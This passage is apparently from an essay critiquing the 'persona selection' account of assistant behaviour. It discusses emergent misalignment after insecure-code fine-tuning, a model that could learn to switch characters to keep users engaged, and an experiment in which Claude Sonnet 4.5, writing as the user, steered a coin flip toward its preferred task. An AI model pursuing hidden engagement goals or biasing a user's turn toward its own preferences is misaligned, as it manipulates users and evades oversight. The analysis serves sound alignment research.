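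The account allows for some of this. Marks and colleagues state that training leaves a range of possible characters and that the context of a conversation makes some likelier than others. They don't claim that the character explains everything an assistant does. These qualifications are reasonable, but they make the account harder to refute, because almost any pattern fits if the character can change with the context. Strange behaviour raises the same problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 once answered that 3 + 5 = 8 is incorrect and then corrected itself, which few human characters would do. Marks and colleagues regard this as a poor performance of the character, but unless someone specifies beforehand what counts as one, no odd answer can be evidence against the account.

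A fair test of persona selection would change which traits go together in the pretraining text. Researchers could pretrain one small model on stories in which careless programmers are cruel and another on stories in which they are kind, then fine-tune both on the same insecure code. Persona selection predicts that the first model will become broadly harmful and the second much less so. If both changed in the same way, persona selection would fail to explain emergent misalignment, the result it seems to explain best.

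Evidence of a goal that belongs to no character would refute the stronger claim that all of the assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from its character. Marks and colleagues describe how such a goal could arise without an elaborate hidden agent. If training rewards a model for keeping users engaged, the model might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The whole system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters had that goal.

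They also report a result that is hard to classify. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task the model tends to prefer and a harmful one, and had the model continue the user's text. In one example, it chose the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The pretrained version typically gave both about equal probability. The assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote as the user. The assistant character's traits may have carried over into the user's turn, or the network may have acquired preferences that don't depend on which character it is simulating. Repeating the test with the model playing characters who have the opposite preferences would help distinguish these explanations.
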